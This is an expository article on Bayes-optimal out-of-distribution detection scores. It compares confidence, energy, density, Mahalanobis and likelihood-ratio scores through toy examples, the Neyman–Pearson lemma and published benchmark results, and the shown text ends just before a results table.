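# Bayes-optimal out-of-distribution scoring: which outliers each detection score assumes

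## The detection problem and what makes a score Bayes-optimal

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into K classes, such as small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It assigns one of those classes to every input, including images of house numbers or random noise, because it has no output for "none of these". A detector gives each input a number, called a score, and flags inputs with low scores so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are called outliers.

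The practical worry is that a classifier will fail silently. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps answering with high confidence on cases it should hand to a doctor. In one of their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The noise still tended to score below real digits, so the probability was useful for ranking inputs even though it was misleading as a measure of confidence.

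### Three scores and a disagreement

For an input x, a neural classifier computes K real numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities that add up to one:

p̂(k|x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Three common detection scores, all with the convention that higher means more likely in-distribution, are:

- confidence score: max_k p̂(k|x)
- energy score: log Σ_k exp f_k(x)
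- density score: p(x|i), the probability density of x among in-distribution inputs

The confidence score is the largest class probability. The energy score uses the same logits but also depends on their overall level, which softmax discards. With two classes and logits 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 and the energy score is 2.13. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the confidence at 0.88 and raises the energy score to 12.13. The density score needs no class labels, but in practice it requires estimating p(x|i) with a generative model, a model of how the inputs are distributed.

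A toy example with two classes and only four kinds of input, a, b, c and d, shows how these scores can disagree. Suppose we know the in-distribution probabilities exactly, as well as the class posterior p(y|x,i), the probability of class y given an in-distribution input x.

| Input | In-distribution probability | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.50 |
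| d | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Density ranks the inputs a, b, c, d, so a detector that uses it flags d first. Confidence ranks them d, a, b, c, so its detector flags c first. Input d is rare but almost certainly belongs to one class, while input c is common but equally likely to belong to either of two classes. By a rule due to Chow, someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers should decline to classify c wherever the outliers lie, but that is a different goal from finding outliers. Density is better for finding outliers if they are mostly d, and confidence is better if they are mostly c. The table contains no information about the outliers, so choosing between the detectors requires an outlier model, which is an explicit choice of p(x|o), the distribution of the outliers.

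### From a mixture to a posterior

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the assumption that a deployed system meets a mixture of both kinds of input:

p(x) = p(x|i) p(i) + p(x|o) p(o)

Here p(i) is the share of in-distribution inputs and p(o) = 1 − p(i) the share of outliers. Bayes' rule then gives the in-distribution posterior, the probability that a particular x is in-distribution:

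p(i|x) = p(x|i) p(i) / p(x)

Replacing p(x) by the two terms of the mixture, and then dividing top and bottom by p(x|o) p(i), shows what this quantity depends on. Write r(x) = p(x|i)/p(x|o) for the density ratio and λ = p(o)/p(i) for the odds of meeting an outlier. Then

p(i|x) = r(x) / ( r(x) + λ )

For any fixed positive λ, this expression increases with r(x). Changing the share of outliers therefore changes the posterior's values but not how it ranks inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also derives this result. Where p(x|o) is zero and p(x|i) is not, r(x) is infinite and the posterior is 1. Where both are zero, the posterior is undefined, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an outlier model that covers the whole input space.

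For example, one outlier model for the toy world puts 70% of the outliers on d, and a second puts 60% on c. The posteriors are based on equal shares of outliers and in-distribution inputs.

| Input | Outliers mostly d: probability | Ratio | Posterior | Outliers mostly c: probability | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| b | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
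| c | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| d | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

With outliers mostly at d, the posterior decreases in the order a, b, c, d, which matches the density score. With outliers mostly at c, the order is d, a, b, c, which matches confidence. If outliers make up only a tenth of all inputs and are mostly at d, the four posteriors rise to 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.39, but the order stays a, b, c, d (b is slightly ahead of c before rounding).

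### Why the density ratio gives the best trade-off

A detector can err by flagging an in-distribution input (a false alarm) or by accepting an outlier (a miss). Flagging more inputs reduces misses but adds false alarms. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson solved the general form of this problem for statistical tests. They fixed the rate of one error and found the rejection region that minimizes the rate of the other. Their result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is to reject wherever the ratio of the two densities falls below a constant.

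Suppose a detector in the toy world may flag 5% of in-distribution inputs and the outliers are mostly d. Flagging every d reaches that limit and catches 70% of the outliers, while flagging a fifth of the c inputs reaches the same limit and catches 2%. If the outliers are mostly c instead, flagging every d catches 2% of them and flagging a fifth of the c inputs catches 12%. The density ratio measures the false alarms per outlier caught, so the best detector flags the inputs with the fewest false alarms per outlier first.

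The proof is a swap argument. Let R be the region where the ratio r(x) is below some threshold t, and let S be any other region with the same in-distribution probability. The part of R outside S and the part of S outside R then also have equal in-distribution probability. Inside R, the outlier density is more than 1/t times the in-distribution density, and outside R it is at most 1/t times. So the part of R outside S holds at least as much outlier probability as the part of S outside R, and S cannot catch more outliers than R for the same number of false alarms. When many inputs fall exactly on the threshold, the detector flags a random fraction of them to meet the false-alarm budget.

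Neither error rate involves p(i) or p(o), since one concerns only in-distribution inputs and the other only outliers. The share of outliers comes in when someone has to choose the threshold. If a false alarm costs c₁ and a miss costs c₂, the cheapest policy flags x when

r(x) < c₂ p(o) / ( c₁ p(i) )

When outliers are mostly at d, misses and false alarms have equal costs, and inliers and outliers are equally common, this rule flags d and accepts the rest. If only one input in a hundred is an outlier, the posterior probability that an input at d is an inlier is 0.88, and flagging nothing has the lowest expected cost. If a miss is then ten times as costly as a false alarm, the rule flags d again. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the density ratio is the optimal score both when false alarms are capped and when errors are assigned costs,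 and that only the threshold differs.

Neyman and Pearson were equally clear that the best rejection region depends on the alternative. They drew a hypothesis as a cluster of points, with two rival clusters in different directions, and compared several rejection regions with the same false-alarm rate. The best region against one rival need not be the best against the other. They also doubted that improbability alone is evidence against a hypothesis, because every exact value of a continuous measurement has probability zero, including ordinary values. Likewise, in detection, a low p(x|i) is evidence of an outlier only when compared with some p(x|o). Järve and colleagues make a similar point by citing an impossibility theorem by Fang and colleagues, which shows that in-distribution data alone are not enough to learn to detect every kind of outlier perfectly.

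A plausible but wrong statistic can considerably raise the rate of missed detections. In one example, Neyman and Pearson test the standard deviation of a normal population whose mean is known, using five observations and a 1% false alarm rate. When the true standard deviation is three times the hypothesized one, the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses the difference 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the optimal criterion.

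### AUC, FPR at 95% TPR, and why only the ranking matters

Benchmarks seldom fix costs, so they need measures that do not depend on them. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that plain accuracy will not do, since a detector that always guesses the more common kind of input can look excellent. They use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted (the true-positive rate, or TPR) against the share of outliers accepted (the false-positive rate, or FPR) as the threshold moves. The area equals a simple probability. Draw x from the in-distribution inputs and z from the outliers, independently:

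AUC = P( s(x) > s(z) ) + ½ P( s(x) = s(z) )

A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The other standard measure is the FPR at 95% TPR, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. The toy world gives these values:

| Outlier model | Score | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly d | Density | 0.84 | 30% |
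| Mostly d | Confidence | 0.19 | 98% |
| Mostly c | Density | 0.65 | 98% |
| Mostly c | Confidence | 0.68 | 88% |

The density detector accepts a, b and c, which hold exactly 95% of the in-distribution probability. The confidence detector accepts d, a and b, which hold 75%, so it also has to accept four fifths of the c inputs to reach 95%. It does far worse than chance when outliers are mostly at d, but beats the density detector when they are mostly at c. In the second case its advantage in AUC is small, because the two scores differ only in where they rank d, and few in-distribution inputs or outliers are at d.

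Some authors, including Paplhám and colleagues, count outliers as the positive class. Their FPR at 95% TPR is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so it is not comparable with a figure that counts in-distribution inputs as positive. AUC is the same under either convention, as long as the score's sign is also reversed. AUC does not account for how common outliers are. In the case where density reaches an AUC of 0.84, if outliers make up 1% of inputs, a detector that flags every d catches 70% of the outliers, but only about one flag in eight is correct.

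Both measures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so doubling every score changes neither. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUC for every possible pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions, and prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

In one direction, applying a strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on comparisons between inputs and the function preserves them all, including ties. For the other direction, suppose the in-distribution always produces the input x and the outlier distribution always produces another input z. The AUC is then 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether x scores above, level with or below z. Two scores with equal AUC for every pair of distributions must therefore agree on every comparison, so each is a strictly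 increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores also have the same FPR at 95% TPR, because any threshold on one translates into a threshold on the other that accepts the same inputs.

Together with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this settles what Bayes-optimal means for a detection score. The density ratio gives the best trade-off at every threshold, and p(i|x) ranks inputs as the density ratio does. Any strictly increasing function of p(i|x) is therefore optimal for AUC and for FPR at 95% TPR. The converse holds for AUC with one qualification. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derive a formula for the loss from a wrong ranking, which in terms of AUC reads

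best AUC − AUC of s = E[ |p(i|X) − p(i|X′)| · 1{s reverses X and X′} ] / ( 2 p(i) p(o) )

where X and X′ are independent draws from the mixture and the indicator 1{…} equals one for a reversed pair and zero otherwise. (With ties in the AUC counted as one half, a tie between inputs of unequal posterior costs half as much as a reversal.) A score is thus optimal when it correctly separates every pair of inputs with different posteriors, apart from pairs that never occur. Inputs with the same posterior may come in any order, and this freedom is the qualification. The formula also shows which mistakes are costly. When the outliers are mostly c, density falls short of the best AUC by 0.03, and five sixths of that comes from the single pair c and d, whose posteriors are far apart.

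FPR at 95% TPR is a weaker test because it uses only one threshold. With outliers mostly at d, a score that ranks the inputs c, b, a, d has the same 30% FPR as density but a lower AUC, 0.81 instead of 0.84.

The result also works in reverse. Given a score s, pick any positive, strictly increasing function g and let the outlier model be

p(x|o) ∝ p(x|i) / g(s(x))

If the right-hand side has a finite total, it can be scaled to a probability distribution. The density ratio is then proportional to g(s(x)), and s is Bayes-optimal for outliers with that distribution. Different choices of g give different outlier models, so a score that is optimal for one model is usually optimal for a whole family. For example, density is optimal for uniform outliers, and it was also optimal in the example above, where 70% of the outliers were on d. An optimality proof for a score is therefore persuasive only to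 the extent that the outlier models in its family are plausible.

### The ideal binary discriminator

In real applications nobody knows p(x|i) or p(x|o) for images or text. What people often have is samples, and samples are enough for estimating the posterior directly. A binary discriminator is a model that learns to tell in-distribution samples from outlier samples. It outputs a number q(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which charges −log q(x) for an in-distribution sample and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier. Averaged over the mixture, the contribution of a particular x is

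−A log q(x) − B log(1 − q(x)), with A = p(x|i) p(i) and B = p(x|o) p(o)

If the model's output at each x is unconstrained, we can minimize this expression separately for each input. The slope is zero where A/q = B/(1 − q), which gives q = A/(A + B) = p(i|x). The ideal output of a discriminator trained with cross-entropy is therefore the optimal detection score, provided the outliers in use follow the same distribution as those in training.

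The proportion of outliers in training need not match the proportion in deployment. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew twice as many outliers as in-distribution images in each training step, but they averaged the loss over each kind separately. This gives the two kinds equal weight, so the ideal output is the posterior for equal shares. The true share in deployment may be quite different, which changes the right threshold but not the ranking.

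*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* applies the same idea to individual pixels, approximating the ratio of the two densities without estimating each one separately. Real outliers were again unavailable for training, so the method uses proxy outliers to stand in for those the system will encounter later.

This analysis describes the ideal solution. A real network has finitely many weights, is trained on finitely many samples, and cannot change its output at one input without changing it at others. The loss does not directly constrain the output in regions with neither kind of training sample. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their equivalences are asymptotic and that convergence to the ideal can be "infinitely slow".

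Their experiments show that two discriminators with the same ideal output can perform differently. They trained discriminators to separate CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million varied photographs. One discriminator was a separate network, and another shared all layers except the last with a classifier for the ten classes. Both had the same ideal output, p(i|x) for the same two distributions. Both were almost perfect on held-out OpenImages pictures, with an FPR at 95% TPR of 0.04% or less. On seven other sets of outliers, the separate network averaged 23.5% and the shared one 19.6%. For photographs of celebrities' faces, the figures were 8.7% and 0.9%. The outlier model was the same for both networks, so it cannot explain those gaps. Neither network reached the ideal output, and the gaps come from differences in what they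 learned.

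## Density scores and density ratios

Flagging the inputs with the lowest density is an old idea, and there are good reasons for it. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addressed the difficulty industrial users had in showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Novel inputs were an important source of errors, so Bishop measured how novel each input was and related this to the reliability of the network's output. A network's outputs are least trustworthy where training examples were scarce. A density score also needs no outlier samples, and an operator can set its threshold from in-distribution data alone, for example at the level that flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

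*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) starts from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated". It treats finding the region where the density exceeds some level ρ as binary classification between the data and a known reference distribution, such as uniform noise. If the reference class carries ρ times the weight of the data class, the best classifier accepts exactly the inputs whose density relative to the reference exceeds ρ. We can't check an estimated region against an unknown density, but we can count classification errors on samples. *Density Level Detection is Classification*, also by Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, uses this interpretation to build a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can) for detecting anomalies.

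The draft textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls density estimation "in theory, the best OOD detection method possible", but warns that it is hard to do well. It argues that density is positive for inputs like the training data and zero for everything else. If outliers occur only where p(x|i) is zero, the claim is correct, and a perfect density estimate separates inliers from outliers whatever the outliers look like.

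When inliers and outliers overlap, the best argument for density is that we don't know how the outliers are distributed. Suppose that one of the four toy inputs a, b, c and d receives 70% of the outliers and the others 10% each, but we have no idea which one receives the 70%. Averaged over the four possibilities, each input has an outlier probability of 0.25. The AUC is an average over outliers, so a score's average AUC across the four cases equals its AUC against uniform outliers. Density is optimal for uniform outliers, so it has the best average AUC.

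### Why density is optimal for uniform outliers

The proof takes one step from the formula for the in-distribution posterior. Scale the pixel values of an image to lie between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a cube with volume 1. Uniform outliers then have density p(x|o) = 1 everywhere, and the density ratio is p(x|i) itself. With λ = p(o)/p(i) as before,

p(i|x) = p(x|i) / ( p(x|i) + λ )

This is the earlier formula with p(x|i) in place of r(x), so the posterior increases with the density and the two scores are equivalent for every λ > 0 (Lemma 3 of Bitterwolf and colleagues). A perfect density model and an ideal binary discriminator trained against uniform noise would therefore rank all inputs identically.

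In the toy world, with outliers at 0.25 each, the result looks like this:

| Score | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.638 | 75% |
| Confidence | 0.438 | 95% |

The share of uniform outliers that a detector accepts is proportional to the volume of its acceptance region. Accepting the inputs with the highest density first gives the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of in-distribution inputs, and so lets in the fewest uniform outliers.

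Density is also optimal for some non-uniform outliers. Suppose the outlier density is proportional to a power of the in-distribution density, p(x|o) ∝ p(x|i)^α. The density ratio is then proportional to p(x|i)^(1−α), so density is optimal whenever α < 1. At α = 0 the outliers are uniform. At α = ½ they lie in the same places as in-distribution inputs but are more spread out. At α = 1 the two distributions coincide and no score can distinguish them. For α > 1, outliers are concentrated in the densest places even more than in-distribution inputs are, and density reverses the optimal ranking because the exponent is negative.

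### Uniform in which coordinates?

The argument from ignorance depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1 with in-distribution density p(x) = 2x, so larger numbers are more common. If the outliers are spread evenly over x, the density score has an AUC of 2/3.

The same inputs can be recorded as u = x². The slope of u is 2x, so this change stretches the axis most where the density is highest. The density of u is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere, so density no longer ranks the inputs and the AUC falls to 1/2, even though neither the inputs nor the outliers have changed. With v = x⁴, the density becomes 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²), which reverses the original ranking and gives an AUC of 1/3.

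The density ratio is the same in terms of x and u. Outliers spread evenly over x have density 1 in terms of x and 1/(2x) in terms of u, so the ratio is 2x / 1 = 2x in terms of x and 1 / (1/(2x)) = 2x in terms of u. Changing from x to u divides both densities by the same stretch factor, which cancels in the ratio.

This holds in any number of dimensions. Let z = f(x) be an invertible change of coordinates, and let J(x) be the factor by which f expands volume near x. The density of z is then p(x|i)/J(x), so a density score in the new coordinates is a density ratio whose outlier model is proportional to J(x). Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing an outlier model. In the example, a density score in u is optimal for outliers spread evenly over u. Those outliers have the same distribution as the in-distribution inputs, so a constant score is optimal.

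Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, take a strictly positive density p(x|i) on a convex region and any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum. They construct a continuous, invertible change of coordinates in which the density at each input equals s(x). It stretches only the last coordinate, by the factor p(x|i)/s(x), and dividing the original density by this factor gives s(x). The factor is the same expression as the outlier model p(x|i)/g(s(x)) from the previous section, with g(s) = s. A change of coordinates can therefore turn any such score into a density score for the same reason that some outlier model makes it optimal.

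Density rankings can depend on the choice of coordinates even when the shape of the distribution is fixed in advance, as in the many generative models that map their inputs to a standard Gaussian. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can leave the Gaussian unchanged and still swap the densities of two chosen points. They first make the distribution uniform, then twist a small ball so that the two points change places, and finally undo the first step. The twist keeps the distribution uniform, so undoing the first step gives back the same Gaussian.

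One example is an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the near-black shades occupy a region of color space a thousand times as large as the white shades do, so black and white have the same density. A density score therefore flags only the dark gray pixels, which are hard to tell from the black ones by eye.

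Dividing discrete inputs into kinds differently has the same effect as stretching an axis. If we split input a of the toy world into ten varieties with probability 0.04 each, every variety has a lower probability than d, at 0.05, so density flags all ten before d. If outliers were uniform over the new list of 13 kinds, 77% of them would be varieties of a. If the outliers have not changed, each variety of a has an outlier probability of 0.025, and its ratio is 0.04/0.025 = 1.6, the same as before the split.

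Le Lan and Dinh conclude that with unlimited data a sound detector should give the same result in any coordinates, as an ideal classifier does. They grant that images are rarely stored in coordinates built to defeat a detector, but point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling also transform the inputs, and that nobody chose those steps with outlier detection in mind. Their theorem shows that density scores are not guaranteed to detect outliers, but only experiments can show how well they do in particular coordinates.

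### Gaussian features and the Mahalanobis distance

A popular way to avoid modelling pixels is to model the features of a trained classifier, meaning the numbers computed in one of its later layers. The usual assumption is that the feature vector z of each class k follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix V shared by all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k measures how far z is from that mean, in units that account for the spread of the features:

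d_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The detector flags inputs whose distance to the nearest class mean, min_k d_k(z), is large. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, states a theorem that this rule is optimal when the outliers are uniform over the feature space. Uniform outliers do make density the optimal score, by the argument above. The open question is whether the smallest distance ranks inputs as density does. If class k has share π_k, the density is

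p(z|i) ∝ Σ_k π_k exp( −d_k(z)/2 )

With equal class shares, the smallest distance identifies the largest term of this sum, while the density is the whole sum, so the two can rank points differently. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, with means −1 and +1 and variance 1. The point z = 0 has squared distance 1 to both means, and z = 1.5 has squared distance 0.25 to the nearer one, so the Mahalanobis rule ranks 0 as more suspicious. But both classes contribute to the density at 0, which is 0.242, compared with 0.185 at 1.5. The density therefore ranks 1.5 as more suspicious, and the theorem is false as stated.

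Ray proves that the log density and −½ min_k d_k(z) stay within log K of each other, up to a constant, and then concludes that one is a monotone function of the other. This does not follow, because two points with similar scores can still be ordered differently. With equal class shares, however, two inputs can change places only if their smallest squared distances differ by less than 2 log K, which is 4.6 for ten classes. In a Gaussian model with 512 features, that difference would be small compared with the standard deviation of an ordinary input's squared distance to its own class mean, which is 32.

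The Mahalanobis rule is exactly optimal when the outlier density is proportional to the in-distribution density divided by its largest term. This ratio is nearly constant wherever one class dominates and rises to as much as K times that level at points equally far from all K means. (The feature region has to be bounded for this to be a probability distribution.) The rule thus suits outliers that are roughly uniform but somewhat more common between the classes.

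The larger difficulty is that a distribution that is uniform over features is not necessarily uniform over images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector they had tuned on OpenImages. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, its FPR at 95% TPR was 0% on uniform pixel noise, 57% on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs from 100 other classes) and 81% on faces. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, its FPR on uniform pixel noise was 46%, evidently because the noise had features similar to those of ordinary images.

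Ray's experiments do not test the theorem. The plain Mahalanobis detector had an average AUC of 0.679 on three sets of outliers, compared with 0.867 for a standard classifier's confidence. Ray's full method reached 0.948, but it also rescales the features, adds more from an earlier layer, and feeds the distance and two other quantities into a small network trained on outlier samples.

### Density models that prefer the outliers

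Image generative models improved quickly in the 2010s, and several could compute p(x|i) exactly or nearly so. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether this made density a usable detection score. Their main model was the flow-based Glow, which learns an invertible map from images to Gaussian noise and uses that map to compute the density. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to CIFAR-10 test images and to images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

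The reported densities are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, yet it assigned a typical SVHN image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

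The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on its own test set and 1.833 on handwritten digits. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference. Two other kinds of model behaved the same way: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), which describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables. But the effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

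The problem also occurs in later models. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous normalising flow, a newer kind of flow than Glow, on CIFAR-10. Its density had an AUC of 0.105 against SVHN and 0.496 against faces. When they trained on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUC was 0.980.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the experiment that Lemma 3 calls for. They compared two density models of CIFAR-10 with a binary discriminator trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. One density model was PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and the other was a VAE. With perfect training, all three would produce the same ranking. The AUCs were:

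| Outliers | PixelCNN++ density | VAE density | Discriminator against uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.071 | 0.210 | 0.712 |
| Classrooms | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.347 |
| Faces | 0.578 | 0.481 | 0.351 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.779 | 0.917 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| OpenImages | 0.705 | 0.556 | 0.447 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.440 | 0.551 | 0.412 |

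All three detectors were perfect on the outliers for which they are optimal by the lemma, but they were unreliable and disagreed with one another on all other outliers.

Uniform noise practically never looks like a photograph, so training a discriminator against it does not constrain how the network ranks one kind of photograph against another. A rough calculation shows how easy the two are to tell apart. Each value in an image file has 256 possible levels, so uniform noise has 8 bits per dimension. By Glow's figures, the density ratio against uniform noise is about 2^13,900 for a typical CIFAR-10 image and 2^17,200 for a typical house number. In both cases the ideal discriminator's output is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw the discriminator's loss fall almost to zero within a few passes through the data, and they call the differences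 between the methods "artifacts of random fluctuation". This may be a fair account of the discriminator, but Glow, PixelCNN, VAEs and a continuous flow all rank house numbers above CIFAR-10, and that consistency needs explaining.

### Wrong outliers, typical sets or bad estimates?

The densities may be accurate and the outlier model wrong. A Gaussian example shows that a wrong outlier model can produce the whole effect by itself. Let in-distribution inputs consist of 3,072 independent standard normal values, and let outliers have the same mean but half the variance (the case α = 2 from above). The density depends only on the sum of the squared values, and a smaller sum means a higher density. The sum is about 3,072 for in-distribution inputs, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 1,536 for outliers, with a standard deviation of 39. Almost every outlier therefore has a higher density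 than almost every in-distribution input, so density has an AUC of practically zero even though we know it exactly. The density ratio reverses the order and has an AUC of practically one.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar dependence on coordinates in Glow. They split the model's log density into a term for the density of the corresponding noise and a term for the expansion factor. House-number images (SVHN) had a slightly lower noise density than CIFAR-10 images, as a detector would need, but a much higher expansion factor, so moving from noise coordinates to pixel coordinates reversed the average ranking. This effect cannot fully explain SVHN's higher density, because SVHN also scored higher under versions of Glow whose map expands volume by the same factor everywhere. For those versions, they explain the gap by the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the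 model.

Another explanation is based on typical sets. In the Gaussian example, the input with the highest density is all zeros, but nearly all random draws lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from it. On this view, a detector should flag inputs whose density is either too high or too low to be typical of the in-distribution. The typicality score is minus the absolute difference between log p(x|i) and its average over in-distribution inputs.

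This score solves the Gaussian example and helps with SVHN, where Bomatter and colleagues found that it raised the AUC from 0.105 to 0.790. Against faces, its AUC was 0.421, because the log densities of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlap. It also flagged many CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, which have unusually high densities. Typicality also assumes an outlier model, in which outliers become more common relative to in-distribution inputs the further the log density lies from its average in either direction. It depends on coordinates as much as density does. Le Lan and Dinh note that in coordinates where the in-distribution is uniform, every input is perfectly typical.

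Bomatter and colleagues propose a detector that uses more than the density. They map each image back to noise and test whether the noise values look like independent draws from a normal distribution. An input whose noise values are all zero would have the highest possible density in those coordinates but would fail this test. Their method had an AUC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against faces.

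A third group argues that the models have learned the wrong density. Bomatter and colleagues credit this argument to Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. The dispute depends on whether the two distributions overlap. If no house number could ever occur as a CIFAR-10 image, its true density is zero, and a model that ranks it first is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either data set makes its density positive everywhere, so assuming no overlap is fragile. But that density can still be extremely small, and adding a little noise to photographs of animals and vehicles would not by itself make house numbers likely.

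These explanations are compatible. The Gaussian example proves that even a perfect density can fail, so better estimation cannot fix every case. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nobody knows the true densities, and some of the failure probably comes from estimation errors that different kinds of model share. Bomatter and colleagues find that simpler images, measured by compressed file size, have higher density, even within CIFAR-10. Lemma 3 holds in either case because its guarantee does not cover SVHN.

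### Explicit background models

If uniform outliers are the wrong assumption, one can state a better one and compute the density ratio. Lemma 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues shows that the equivalence of the density ratio and the in-distribution posterior, described in the previous section, holds for any outlier model that is positive everywhere. Two density models, one for in-distribution inputs and one for outliers, therefore aim at the same ranking as a single discriminator between the two kinds of input. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend ratios, because they do not depend on coordinates and make the assumption about outliers explicit. Using a ratio requires someone to supply the outlier density p(x|o).

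In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed an influential score that uses two density models. As Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, one model is trained on the in-distribution data and the other, the background model, on randomly mutated copies of the same data. The score is the log density under the first model minus the log density under the second. Mutation destroys much of the content of an image or sentence but leaves surface features, such as overall brightness or common words. If those features raise both densities equally, they cancel in the ratio.

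The score depends on how the inputs are mutated. If mutation replaced a share m of the inputs entirely with uniform noise, the background density would be (1 − m) p(x|i) + m. Dividing p(x|i) by this gives a score that still increases with p(x|i), so the method would be equivalent to plain density. Mutating single pixels gives a different score because it changes nearly every image slightly but preserves its general appearance. By Lemma 2, the ideal version of this score is optimal for detecting mutated training images. SVHN contains house numbers rather than mutated photographs of animals and vehicles, so using the score there also relies on the hypothesis that the surface features cancel for those images.

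Gangal and colleagues applied the method to sentences that people type or speak to a digital assistant. They created the background data by replacing random words, and they collected about 4,590 sentences that annotators wrote to fall outside the assistant's tasks, such as "fix a pot of coffee". The likelihood ratio matched or beat earlier methods on all their data sets, with larger gains on the annotators' sentences than on outliers made by holding out classes. It also discriminated better than plain likelihood. They also estimated p(x|i) by adding up separate densities for each class, which uses the labels but still gives a density.

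The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same correction to classifier features. It fits one additional Gaussian to the features of all classes together, and subtracts the squared distance d₀(z) under that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class:

min_k d_k(z) − d₀(z)

Minus half of this quantity is, up to constants, the log density of the nearest class minus the log density of the overall Gaussian. The implied outliers therefore follow the overall Gaussian, which is spread like the in-distribution data as a whole but isn't divided into classes. If some features are independent of the rest and have the same distribution in every class, they add the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel. This removes variation unrelated to the classes, but it also means the score cannot detect outliers that are unusual only in those features.

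The change in ranking can be large. In the example with class means −1 and +1, the overall Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 2. The points z = 0 and z = 4 have squared distances of 1 and 9 to the nearest class mean, but subtracting their squared distances to the overall Gaussian, 0 and 8, gives both a relative distance of 1. The midpoint between the classes now scores the same as a point far outside both, because the assumed outliers are densest at the midpoint.

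On images, the evidence for explicit background models is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the likelihood ratio with Ren and colleagues' code and settings, using CIFAR-10 and a background of CIFAR-10 images with 10% of their pixels mutated. They also trained a binary discriminator between the same two sets. Lemma 2 gives both the same ideal ranking. The AUCs were:

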